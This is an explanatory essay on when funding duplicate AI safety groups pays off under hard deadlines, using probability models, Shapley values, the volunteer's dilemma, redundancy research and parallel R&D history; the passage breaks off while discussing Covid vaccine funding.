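# Duplicated AI safety work as insurance against a missed deadline

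## What a deadline does to the value of a second group

Much AI safety work stays useful for years, but some has to be finished by a certain date, such as evidence for legislators before they vote, test results before a company releases a model, or a technical standard before the law that relies on it takes effect. Sometimes several groups prepare the same thing for the same date. This duplication uses money and scarce expertise, and if every group finishes on time, the extra copies are usually unnecessary. But it also works as insurance, because if one group is late, another may still finish on time. A simple probability model can show how much that insurance is worth.

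The Canadian government held a consultation on AI transparency from July 23 to September 23, 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) lists five areas for comment, including the tracking of serious incidents. Suppose two groups each spent the summer on a technical submission about what a company should report after an incident, to whom and how soon, and reached the same recommendations. If both groups met the deadline, officials would have learned little from the second submission. But if the first group's lead author fell ill in mid-September and the draft stalled, the second submission would have been the only one of the two that officials received.

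The deliverable here is the submission, which must be finished by the deadline. A deadline is hard if the deliverable loses all or nearly all its value afterward. The on-time probability, p, is the chance that one group finishes a usable deliverable by the deadline, so a punctual submission full of errors does not count. The marginal value of a group is the expected value it adds, given the groups already at work.

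Computer scientists draw a similar line between tasks. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Real-Time Systems* describes a continuum from systems in which timing doesn't matter to hard real-time systems, in which the value of a result drops abruptly at the deadline. A late result can then be worse than none, because producing it tied up resources that other tasks could have used. Between these extremes are soft real-time systems, in which a late result keeps some value, though that value declines gradually. Similarly, a research group that misses a hard deadline has also lost a summer it could have spent on something else.

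The Canadian deadline is probably somewhat less strict than it looks. The department announced a closing date but no rule for late submissions, and it planned to review what it received before publishing a summary. A group that missed September 23 could also still have published its paper elsewhere. Few real deadlines eliminate all the value of late work. The model below can allow for this if V, the value at stake, includes only the value lost when the deadline passes.

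### The chance that at least one group is on time

Let one group have an on-time probability of 0.6. This number and the others in the model are illustrations that make the arithmetic easy; they are not estimates of how AI safety groups perform. Add a second group, also with p = 0.6, whose delays have nothing to do with those of the first. Both miss the date with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one meets it with probability 0.84. A third group brings the figure to 0.936. For n groups:

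Chance that at least one is on time = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Engineers use the same calculation for spare parts. *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers technical letter on reliability, gives a parallel system's chance of failure as the product of its components' separate chances of failure, since the system fails only when all of them fail. The components need not be equally reliable, and the same is true of groups. A second group with only a 0.3 probability of finishing on time would still raise the probability that at least one group does from 0.6 to 0.72.

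The nth group makes a difference only if it is on time and every one of the others is late. Its marginal value is therefore:

Marginal value of the nth group = p(1 − p)^(n − 1) × V

If V is 100, the first group adds 60, the second 24 and the third 9.6. Each is worth 0.4 times the one before it. In general the second group is worth (1 − p) times the first, so the factor by which to mark it down is the chance that the first group fails. This bears directly on the replaceability argument, the view that work earns little credit if someone else would have done it anyway. The fact that another group is already on the job removes the second group's value entirely only if the other group is certain to finish. At p = 0.9 the second group is worth a tenth of the first; at p = 0.2 it is worth four-fifths. (The order matters only for assigning credit: Shapley values, which average each group's contribution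 over every order of joining, would give two equal groups 42 each.)

In absolute terms, a second group of the same quality adds most when p is 0.5, where it adds 25 out of 100. It adds 9 at p = 0.9, because the first group will probably meet the deadline, and also 9 at p = 0.1, because the second group will probably be late too. Duplicating very unreliable groups is therefore weak insurance unless there are many of them.

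The formula assumes that the first usable copy delivers all the value. In a consultation, a second copy may add value, since officials may give more weight to a recommendation they hear twice, or the two groups may bring different evidence. The assumption fails altogether if a regulator will act on a test result only when two groups have found it independently, because one group alone then delivers nothing. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, part of an engineering handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the standard model for such cases, "r out of n", in which at least r of n components must work. When two results are required, the second group is necessary and only a third serves as a spare. With p = 0.6, two groups succeed with probability 0.36 and three with probability 0.648.

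Everything so far depends on p, the probability that a group finishes on time, and people tend to overestimate their own. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take but did not underestimate how long other people's would. When 37 psychology students forecast how long their theses would take, the average forecast was 33.9 days and the average actual time was 55.5 days. Even their forecasts for everything going as badly as possible averaged only 48.6 days. About 30% finished in the time they had predicted. That 30% is not an estimate of p, because the students were measured against their own forecasts rather than a deadline set by someone else. But the same optimism would lead a group to undervalue a second one. A group that believes its p is 0.9 will think a second group of equal quality adds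 9 percentage points to the chance of meeting the deadline. If p is actually 0.6 for both, the second group adds 24 points. An outsider's estimate of p is probably better.

Data on large projects imply an on-time rate between about 8.5% and 60%. In Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), Gardner, co-author of *How Big Things Get Done*, says that a little under half of projects finish on budget and about 8.5% finish both on budget and on time. The on-time rate must therefore be at least 8.5%, and since roughly 40% of projects were on budget but late, it can be no more than about 60%. The illustrative 0.6 is at the top of that range. Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) puts the share of projects that also delivered their promised benefits at about 0.5%, so a deliverable that arrives on time may still be unusable. These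 data cover projects across every sector, and a 20-page submission is much easier to finish on time than a railway.

### The same work without a deadline

Now suppose the groups are developing a method for testing AI models, and the method will be useful whenever it arrives. Let each group's completion time follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 12 months, so that a group that has not finished has the same chance of finishing in the next month however long it has been working. One group has a 63% chance of finishing within 12 months (1 − e^(−1)). With two independent groups, the chance that at least one finishes in that time is 86% (1 − e^(−2)).

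If the method is worthless after month 12, the second group adds 23 percentage points to the chance of finishing in time, which is 37% of what the first group contributes. Without a cutoff, the second group only brings the average completion time forward from 12 months to 6. If the method then yields a steady benefit until 20 years after the start, one group provides 228 months of benefit on average and two provide 234, a gain of 2.6%. Relative to the first group, the second is therefore worth about fourteen times as much when there is a cutoff, even though the groups and their completion times are the same in both cases.

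This contrast does not depend on the exponential distribution, which somewhat favors the second group when there is no cutoff because it spreads completion times widely. If each group is equally likely to finish at any moment between months 6 and 18, the second group saves only 2 months on average, a gain of less than 1%. With a cutoff at month 12, the second group raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%.

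Most of the difference comes from what happens to a late result. Without a deadline, a group that hasn't finished by month 12 keeps working and still gets most of the benefit. A funder can also wait to see whether the first group gets stuck and pay for a second only then. NIST describes the engineering version, the standby model, in which the redundant unit stays switched off until a failed unit needs replacing. A hard deadline leaves less room for waiting, and a standby group that starts at month 12 is worth nothing. In the exponential example, a standby group that starts at month 6 if the first hasn't finished gives a 78% chance of success by month 12, against 86% for two groups that start together. The funder would need the standby group only 61% of the time, so standby could still be the better bargain.

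Work that loses value gradually falls in between. In the exponential example, the second group is worth about 10% of the first if a deliverable's value halves every three years, and 26% if it halves every year. When nobody knows the date of a deadline, such as the arrival of much more capable AI, the expected value of the work also falls gradually the longer it takes, even if the actual loss turns out to be sudden.

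Duplicated work can still be worthwhile without a deadline. Getting a very valuable method six months sooner may be worth many times the cost of a second group. But the case for the second group then depends on the benefit per month, and the insurance argument adds little to it.

### When the groups fail together

The figure of 0.84 is correct only if the two groups' delays are independent. In practice, groups working on the same subject often depend on the same things. A company may withhold data that both need, or both may build on the same mistaken measurement. A shared cause of failure is anything like this that makes all the groups miss the deadline.

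Suppose that a shared cause strikes with probability 0.2 and that each group's overall on-time probability is still 0.6. When the shared cause does not strike, each group must then succeed with probability 0.75, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The chance that at least one of two groups is on time becomes 0.8 × (1 − 0.25²) = 0.75. If c is the probability of the shared cause, the general formula is:

Chance that at least one is on time = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p/(1 − c))^n]

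The table compares the two cases, again with illustrative numbers.

| Number of groups | On time, independent groups | Added by the last group | On time, with a shared cause | Added by the last group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.240 | 0.750 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.936 | 0.096 | 0.788 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.974 | 0.038 | 0.797 | 0.009 |

The right-hand total cannot exceed 0.8, however many groups there are. The shared cause also reduces the second group's value from two-fifths of the first's to a quarter, although the second group is just as likely to be on time as before. The second group is needed only when the first is late, and the shared cause makes it more likely to be late in those cases too. It is on time in 60% of them when the groups are independent, but in only 37.5% with the shared cause.

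Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure and describe it by the share of a component's failures that come from the common cause. In the example the share is half, 0.2 out of 0.4. When there are many spares, a far smaller share can largely determine the chance that they all fail. Ten independent parts that each fail 1% of the time have a one in a hundred billion billion chance of all failing. If one in every hundred of each part's failures comes from a cause that affects all ten, the chance is about one in 10,000.

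A funder therefore cannot value a second group from its track record alone. Two groups with the same p may be nearly perfect spares for each other or nearly useless ones, depending on why they tend to be late. A weaker group may even be the better choice. In the example, a second group with an on-time probability of only 0.4 that is immune to the shared cause adds 0.16, while a stronger group exposed to it adds 0.15.

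### Adding, strengthening or splitting a group

Another group is worth funding as long as its marginal value exceeds its cost. If each group costs 10, in the same units as V, then two independent groups are worth funding when V is 100, but a third, which adds 9.6, is not. When V is 1,000, five are worth funding, or three if the shared cause is present. The number of groups worth funding therefore grows much more slowly than V.

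The money could instead be used to strengthen the first group. If that costs the same as adding a second group, it is the better choice only if it raises p from 0.6 to more than 0.84, which means cutting the group's chance of failure by more than 60%. That may be possible when the group has one obvious bottleneck, such as lacking a lawyer or an editor, but a general increase in budget is unlikely to achieve it.

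With the shared cause in place, the second group is less useful, so strengthening the first group only has to raise its chance of success to 0.75 to match adding a second. But strengthening cannot raise that chance above 0.8 unless it deals with the shared cause. Removing the cause would give a single group a 0.75 chance, the same as adding a second group, and would give two groups a chance of about 0.94. If the shared cause is missing data, persuading the company to release the data early may therefore help more than paying another team that would also have to wait for it.

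A third option is to split the first group in two. This adds no salaries, but each half is likely to be slower than the whole. Two independent halves are more likely to meet the deadline than the undivided group only if each has an on-time probability above about 0.37, where 1 − (1 − p)² equals 0.6. With the shared cause, each half needs more than 0.40. In the exponential example, two halves that each work at half speed would finish within 12 months with probability 39% each and 63% together, the same as the undivided group. Splitting therefore helps only if the halves lose less than half their speed. Small teams spend less time coordinating, so this might be possible for a literature review or a set of separable tests. It is much less plausible for a deliverable that needs an engineer, a statistician and a lawyer when the group has one of each.

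The same threshold applies when a newly funded group competes with the first for reviewers, interviewees or specialist staff. If the competition lowers each group's chance of finishing on time below about 0.37, the chance that at least one group meets the deadline is lower than the first group's chance was on its own.

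## The replaceability argument, and what happens when every group follows it

The replaceability argument usually appears as career advice. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), Benjamin Todd, a founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have taken it and saved many of the same patients. Her counterfactual impact, the value of the world with her work minus its value without it, is therefore less than 100 lives.

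Counterfactual impact can even be negative. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* describes a bystander who pushes paramedics aside to revive an injured person and damages the person's spine. The paramedics could have achieved a full recovery. The resulting advice is to choose neglected problems, because in a crowded field someone else would probably have done the same work soon afterward.

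This is good advice for a research group choosing between projects. Suppose the group could write the second submission to one consultation or the only submission to another, and the two consultations matter equally. If every group has a 0.6 probability of submitting on time and V is 100, the second submission adds 24 and the only submission adds 60. The neglected consultation is the better choice unless it matters less than 40% as much as the other one. People who complain that AI safety work is duplicative are relying on a comparison like this, and their complaint is reasonable whenever nobody is doing some important piece of work.

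The argument goes wrong when people treat a reduced impact as no impact. Todd objects to the reasoning that someone would have little impact at an effective nonprofit because another applicant would take the job. He points out that half of a large impact is still large, and that nobody knows in general how big the reduction is. The employer may find no other suitable person, or the top candidate may be much better than the next one. The person who would otherwise have taken the job can also do something useful elsewhere. Todd also apologized for early 80,000 Hours presentations that made direct impact sound typically close to zero, which he feared had put people off jobs at high-impact organizations.

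### From jobs to projects

A job usually goes to one person, but two groups can write the same report at the same time. The second group then produces a copy that may or may not be needed, rather than replacing the first group. This changes how well the objections to the replaceability argument apply to duplicated work.

Todd's first reason applies to projects too, since there may be no other group willing to do the work. His point about better candidates also applies, because officials can use the better report if both groups deliver. The simple model leaves out this benefit. Suppose the second group's report would be worth 120 and the first group's 100. The second group then adds 36 instead of 24, because it improves the outcome even when the first group is on time. Todd's third reason is weaker for projects, because a group that withdraws in the last week frees much less time for other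 work than one that withdraws in the first.

Ben Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* raises three more objections. Some firms, such as the trading firm Jane Street, hire every qualified person they can find, so a new employee takes nobody's place. In an ordinary labor market, an extra applicant still increases total employment somewhat. Outsiders also know too little about hiring to work out what would have happened without them.

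The point about firms that hire everyone qualified is only a weak argument for a duplicate project. Two traders at the same firm can both make profitable trades, but officials may need only one submission, even if a funder can fund both groups.

Kuhn's point about labor markets also applies to projects, though in a different form. In a comment on Kuhn's post, Todd suggested that one more person seeking a job adds only 0.2 to 0.8 of a job. Projects have no wage to adjust, but one group may drop out when it hears about another. If the first group would drop out half the time, the second adds 12 on average instead of 24, plus whatever the first group achieves with the time it saves.

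Research groups rarely publish the state of their drafts, so not knowing other people's plans is probably an even bigger problem for projects than for jobs. But a group that can't see another's progress still has to estimate the chance that the other will deliver. A commenter named Paul made a similar point in reply to Kuhn, saying that not knowing how a labor market works is no reason to assume that joining it adds exactly one worker.

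### Two groups facing the same date

Now suppose two groups are each certain to finish by the deadline. If either leaves, the other still delivers, so each has zero counterfactual impact. If both leave for that reason, neither delivers, because each group's calculation is correct only while the other stays.

The problem remains when success is uncertain and the work is expensive. Suppose each group again has a 0.6 probability of finishing on time, V is 100, and each group's work costs 30. One group working alone is worth 60 − 30 = 30, and two are worth 84 − 60 = 24, so it is best for exactly one to work. If each assumes that the other will go ahead, both leave and the whole 30 is lost, whereas if each assumes that the other will leave, both stay and only 6 is lost. Two groups that can't find out each other's plans should therefore both go ahead, because unnecessary duplication loses less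 than leaving the work undone. If the work costs each group more than 42, duplication loses more.

David Manheim, in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, sees a similar problem in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He imagines three teams working on a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. If a working vaccine were worth three times the cost of a team, Manheim argues, funders who counted only each team's 12.5% chance would pay for none of them, even though a single team working alone would be worth 1.5 times its cost.

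A commenter replied that 12.5% is correct only if the other two teams are certain to go ahead. If they are also deciding whether to proceed, each team's expected contribution is higher, because it may end up working alone. Teams that share a goal can also talk to each other and agree on how many should continue. This reply seems right, because the funders' error is in their forecast of what the other teams will do, and a better forecast would correct it without a new definition of impact. Manheim answered that telling people to forecast better amounts to telling them to get the right answer. That objection is fair when nobody can find out what the others intend, but two groups preparing submissions for the same deadline can usually find out each other's plans.

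### Counterfactual impact and Shapley values

Counterfactual impact is also an awkward way to share credit. Nuño Sempere's *Shapley values* uses the example of Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Each would have invented it without the other, so each has zero counterfactual impact and nobody gets credit for calculus. The same reasoning can excuse harm. If ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, any one of them can say that the other nine would have done the damage anyway.

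Sempere proposes using the Shapley value instead, which averages the difference a participant makes over every order in which the participants could join. The shares always add up to the total, equal participants get equal shares, and someone who never makes a difference gets nothing. Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit, and each person who released the AI model gets a tenth of the blame.

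For two groups at p = 0.6, each group's share of 0.42 of V is the average of the 0.60 it would add by joining first and the 0.24 it would add by joining second. For N identical groups that each pay a cost c, counterfactual impact is the marginal value of the Nth group minus c. In the comments on Manheim's post, Vasco Grilo derived the corresponding Shapley value:

Shapley value of each group = [1 − (1 − p)^N] / N × V − c

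Ignoring costs, two groups at p = 0.6 each have a counterfactual impact of 0.24, or 0.48 combined, but the probability that at least one delivers on time is 0.84. The difference of 0.36 is the probability that both are on time. When both are, removing either group would not change the result, so neither has any counterfactual impact. The Shapley value splits the 0.36 evenly, which raises each group's share from 0.24 to 0.42.

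Sempere goes further and recommends that people choose their actions by Shapley value. In his main example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of value, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. The joint project fails if either of them withdraws, so each has a counterfactual impact of 15, and two people maximizing counterfactual impact may choose it. Their Shapley values in the joint project are only 7.5 each. If they fund separate projects, each person's counterfactual impact and Shapley value are both 10, so two people maximizing Shapley value would choose the separate projects and produce 20 units in total.

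The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments on Sempere's post that this works only while both decisions are open. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 toward the joint project. Alice can complete it and produce 15 units, or fund a separate project and produce 10. Her Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the separate one, so if she goes by Shapley values, she picks the separate project and leaves the world worse off. Ord proposes treating others' existing commitments as fixed and using Shapley values only for decisions that are still "live". He also counts donors as committed if they are sure to support the project but have not yet paid. Another commenter objected that a correct Shapley calculation would already treat Bob's payment as fixed. But once everyone else's choice is fixed, Alice is the only participant left, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual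 impact.

When groups use the Shapley value to decide whether to duplicate work, too many may join. In the earlier example of two groups that cost 30 each, if the first is already committed, a second that goes by its Shapley value of 42 will join, although it adds only 24. A commenter on Manheim's post gave a case with three groups in which p is 0.5, success is worth 8 and each group costs 2. One or two groups produce a net value of 2, and three produce a net value of 1. With three groups, each group's Shapley value after costs is one-third, which is still positive, so all three join. Grilo replied that a positive value shows only that joining beats doing nothing, and that a sensible group would compare it with its other options. That would stop some unnecessary groups from joining, but the second group in the earlier example would still use 42 in its comparison when it adds only 24.

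For identical groups, the Shapley value is positive exactly when all of them working is better than none working, which is why the break-even cost for the two groups above was 42. The Shapley value is useful if the groups must all follow the same rule and can't communicate. But a group deciding whether to join usually knows something about the others, and it should use its expected counterfactual impact instead. In reply to another commenter, Manheim conceded that Shapley values were "the wrong tool", though he still thought funders' usual counterfactual reasoning worked against cooperation.

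Shapley values are better for sharing credit after the work is done. If two groups both met the deadline, a funder that concluded each had achieved nothing would penalize both for having a reliable partner, and groups would have reason to avoid projects with adequate backup. But the funder shouldn't promise Shapley shares as payment to anyone who joins. If two groups split a prize of 100 whenever at least one delivered, each could expect 42, so a second group with costs of 30 would join even though it would add only 24.

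### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) used a game to model a problem faced by groups that can't coordinate. Each player decides whether to volunteer for a task that requires some sacrifice. One volunteer is enough to give everyone the benefit, so any extra volunteers make the sacrifice for nothing. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses the benefit.

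Let r be the cost of volunteering divided by the benefit to each player. There are N stable outcomes in which exactly one player volunteers, but players who can't communicate have no way to decide who it will be. In the remaining symmetric solution, the mixed equilibrium, each volunteers with the same probability, q. A player is willing to leave the decision to chance only if volunteering and waiting are equally good. That requires the chance that none of the others volunteers to equal r:

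(1 − q)^(N − 1) = r

The chance that nobody volunteers is r multiplied by the chance that the remaining player doesn't volunteer either, which gives r^(N/(N − 1)). As the number of players grows, each becomes less likely to volunteer, and the chance that nobody does rises toward r. The table shows the result when volunteering costs a tenth of the benefit.

| Players | Chance that each volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
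|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2% | 9.8% |

This result assumes that the players choose at the same moment without talking, that they have the same costs and benefits and know it, and that a volunteer always succeeds. It doesn't require them to be selfish. Suppose all the groups care only about the total value produced minus the total cost. If they can't talk and must all use the same q, the best q satisfies the same equation, with r now equal to the cost divided by V. They could do better by talking to each other, but not by becoming more dedicated to the cause.

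The assumption that volunteers always succeed matters just as much. If each group succeeds with probability p = 0.6, V is 100 and each group costs 10, two groups are worth funding but a third is not. Two groups should then both work, and the dilemma arises only when there is a third. Unreliable groups therefore have less reason to leave the work to each other than the basic game implies.

### How people behave in experiments

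People generally volunteer more often than the mixed equilibrium predicts. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once, in groups ranging from 3 to about 100. A volunteer gave everyone 10 euros. When volunteering cost 5 euros, 31% volunteered in groups of 3, 20% in groups of 15, 23% in the group of 39 and 21% in the group of about 100. When it cost 8 euros, the rates were 20%, 11%, 23% and 18%.

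Small groups failed most often. At least one person volunteered in 67% of the groups of 3 when the cost was 5 euros, and in 41% when it was 8. All 12 groups of 15 had a volunteer, although the mixed equilibrium gives a chance of only 52% at the lower cost and 21% at the higher one. The groups of 39 and about 100 also succeeded, but there was only one of each size at each cost, so they are weaker evidence. Even after paying for several volunteers, groups of 15 earned more than 90% of what they could have earned with exactly one. Groups of 3 earned 61% at the lower cost and 34% at the higher, mainly because many had no volunteer.

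*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) also found that larger groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer, which contradicts the equilibrium prediction. The groups had between 2 and 12 members and played 20 rounds. Individuals volunteered less often as group size increased, as the theory predicts, but the drop was too small to cancel the effect of having more people. The pattern fits a model that adds random variation to the players' choices.

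A field experiment came closer to ordinary work. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people on an online platform to rate 30 user comments, including whether they contained hate speech. The workers could then volunteer to rate 30 more, and the whole team received a bonus of 0.90 euros if at least one member did. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. At those rates, about one in ten three-person teams would have no volunteer, while a team of 300 would have more than 150 people doing a job that needed one.

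The workers had good reason to think the ratings mattered, since researchers would use them to study hate speech. When the experimenters told another set of workers that volunteering mattered only for the money, team size did affect their choices. Workers who thought someone else would probably volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of what the replaceability argument recommends. If AI safety researchers behave similarly, a field with many groups is more likely to have too many working on an important deliverable than none. But these volunteers gave up a few euros or a few minutes, whereas a research group gives up months, and its funder may apply the replaceability argument deliberately.

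Waiting to see whether someone else will act is riskier for a research group than for participants in an experiment. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (2017) in which groups of three had 2 minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited all of them. About 84% of the groups succeeded, and in about two-thirds of those the investment came in the last moments. Participants could wait that long because investing took only a click, but a research group that starts a technical report in the last week will probably miss the deadline.

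### When a backup makes groups less reliable

The argument so far assumes that a second group doesn't affect how hard the first one works. Political scientist Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this assumption can be false. After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, but Sagan argued, for three reasons, that extra guards could make the sites less secure. An added guard can create a new way for the whole system to fail, for example by secretly working with the attackers. Guards may shirk because they expect their colleagues to do the work. And an organization that feels safer may take bigger risks, which Sagan called overcompensation.

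All three could affect research groups. If a company shares confidential data with a second group, a leak becomes more likely, and the company might respond to one by cutting off both groups. A group that knows about a backup may finish its draft late, or switch to a more ambitious method that it would never have tried alone. Suppose that each of two groups relies on the other and its on-time probability falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The chance that at least one delivers on time is then 0.64, barely better than the 0.60 from a single group that believed it was alone. As with groups that compete for the same staff, adding the second group lowers the chance of on-time delivery once both probabilities fall below about 0.37.

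How serious this is depends on how much people slacken, which Sagan's argument can't settle. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on the numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If the guards succeed or fail independently, two are 84% effective together, four are 76% effective and six are useless. Bunn changed only the form of the reduction, multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each new guard. Five guards are then about 92% effective together, and total effectiveness declines slowly after that. With a factor of 0.95, total effectiveness rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards.

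Bunn also gave reasons why extra guards might make each one more effective. Some guards said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and they might fight if there were more of them. Similarly, a small research group facing an impossible workload may be less likely to give up if another group is working on the same problem. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system using Sagan's ideas, and the results supported two of his three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is at a particular site.

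Bunn's answer was to collect data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into real facilities. A funder could similarly check each group's draft at agreed dates. Early drafts would show whether either group was slipping after learning about the other, while there was still time to respond. The funder could also refuse to treat one group's existence as a reason to relax the other's deadline, which would remove one of the easiest ways to slacken.

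### Working on a deliverable and finishing it

A group that is said to be "already on it" may still not deliver in time. It may only have announced a plan, it may have started and then moved its staff to other work, or it may miss the deadline. The replaceability discount should be the chance that the group delivers a usable result in time, which is smaller than the chance that it is working on one.

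The gap between joining a project and finishing it can be large. In the experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues, 3,344 people joined the job and read the instructions, but only 2,203 finished the first set of ratings. The researchers describe this dropout rate, about a third, as typical of online labor markets. Research groups have contracts and reputations to protect, so they probably abandon projects less often than people who signed up for a 0.90-euro task, but they too may start a project and not finish it.

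A deadline makes the difference more important. 80,000 Hours' advice to avoid crowded fields assumes that someone else would have done the work soon afterward. For most research, a few weeks' delay does little harm, so the discount is close to the chance that another group does the work at all. With a hard deadline, only work that others would have finished by then should count toward the discount.

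Suppose a funder hears that another group plans to write a submission. There is a 70% chance that the group will work on it until the deadline, and a 60% chance that it will then finish on time, so the chance of delivery is 42%. If an on-time submission is worth 100, a new group with a 60% chance of finishing on time would add about 35. The funder would estimate zero if it treated the announcement as a finished submission, and 24 if it assumed the other group was certain to work until the deadline. If the new group costs 30, either mistake would lead the funder to reject a group worth funding.

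It could do better still by first asking whether the other group is going ahead. If that group is fully staffed and working, the new one adds 24, which is less than the 30 it costs. If the plan has fallen through, the new group adds 60. Funding the new group without asking has an expected net value of about 5. Asking first, and funding it only if the other group has dropped out, raises that to 9.

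## Covid-19 vaccines: paying for several candidates to save time

In May 2020 the US government launched a program to support several Covid-19 vaccines at once, before anyone knew whether any of them would work. One funder could decide how many efforts to pay for and which ones, so the developers didn't have to guess how many others would go ahead. Economists call a set of efforts chosen this way a portfolio. The theory of how large a portfolio should be began with work on weapons, long before the pandemic.

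### Testing cheaply before committing

The economist Richard Nelson examined the question at RAND, a research organization studying how the US Air Force developed new aircraft and missiles. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) proposed running several projects side by side in the early stages, when work is still cheap. The case was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the whole system.

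Nelson published a version of the analysis in 1961, and *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through its main example. A prototype of a fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete. Otherwise the design is poor, and completing it takes $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once, but it completes only one design, choosing a good one if there is one.

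| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost plus $1 million per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

The second prototype saves money as well as time. It costs $10 million but cuts the expected cost of the later work by $12 million, because it makes a good design more likely. Nelson assumed that each month saved was worth $1 million to the Air Force, and at that value three prototypes are the best choice.

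The savings depend on dropping the extra designs after the test. Completing all three would cost $270 million on average instead of about $91 million. A funder of research groups could similarly pay three groups for an outline and a pilot study, then pay only the most promising one to finish.

Early rankings can be wrong. During the Second World War, the United States initially supported five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb, and Scherer notes that the ranking of their apparent prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, centrifugal separation was one of the two favorites. It proved unworkable at the time, and the authorities canceled its production plant within a year. If they had kept only one method in 1941, it might have been this one. RAND's summary of *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* suggests that it may even be worth fully developing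 several systems and choosing between them only when ordering production.

### All at once or one after another

Scherer's main objection is that Nelson compared only prototypes built at the same time. The Air Force could instead build one, test it, and start another only if the first design proved poor. With up to three prototypes in sequence, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, lower than for any parallel option, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Building two at once is better than building up to three in sequence only if saving a month is worth more than about $510,000.

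A hard deadline changes this comparison. Suppose the aircraft is worthless unless it is ready by month 40. Building one prototype gives a 40% chance of success, and building three at once gives 78%. Building three in sequence still gives only 40%, because the second test would end in month 40, leaving no time for the remaining development.

Scherer's calculations show that a funder should support more projects when success would bring larger benefits, and when each project is less likely to succeed. In one example, each project has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest plan is to start 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the following periods, stopping once a project succeeds. The funder pays for 60 projects in the worst case, but only about 23 on average.

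Starting all 60 at once would give the same chance of success at about 2.6 times the expected cost. A funder that needed the result by the end of the first period would still have to start them all at once, because the first 6 projects have only a 26% chance of producing a success.

Spreading projects over time matters more than the exact schedule. Running ten projects in every period would mean paying for about 24 on average, only one more than the best plan. In a separate calculation, Scherer found that spreading projects over two periods was much more profitable than running them all in one, while a third or fourth period added little. Waiting becomes more attractive if later teams can learn from earlier failures, and less attractive if teams working at the same time can learn from each other.

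### One funder or many rivals

Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". The economist Pankaj Tandon found that some duplication is justified because it raises the chance of success, but that there can be too much of it when rivals are free to enter.

The earlier model shows why. If p is 0.6, V is 100 and each group costs 10, a single funder would stop at two groups, for a net value of 64. If groups instead decide for themselves whether to compete for a prize of 100, and all those that succeed have an equal chance of winning it, nine will enter, since each can still expect to win about 11. The chance of success rises to almost 100%, but the net value falls to about 10. Each group counts its whole chance of winning the prize, including cases where another group would have succeeded anyway, whereas a single funder counts only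 the increase in the chance of success.

There can also be too few rivals, because the reward for success is often much smaller than its value to society. With a prize of 25, two groups enter, which is the number the funder would choose. With a prize of 15, none enter, although one group would produce a net value of 50.

Vaccine makers faced the second problem. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) estimates that raising the world's vaccine capacity in January 2021 from 2 billion to 3 billion courses a year would have been worth $1.75 trillion to society. Manufacturers would have earned about $30 billion in extra revenue, less than 2% of that value. Companies that considered only their own profits would therefore have built far too little capacity.

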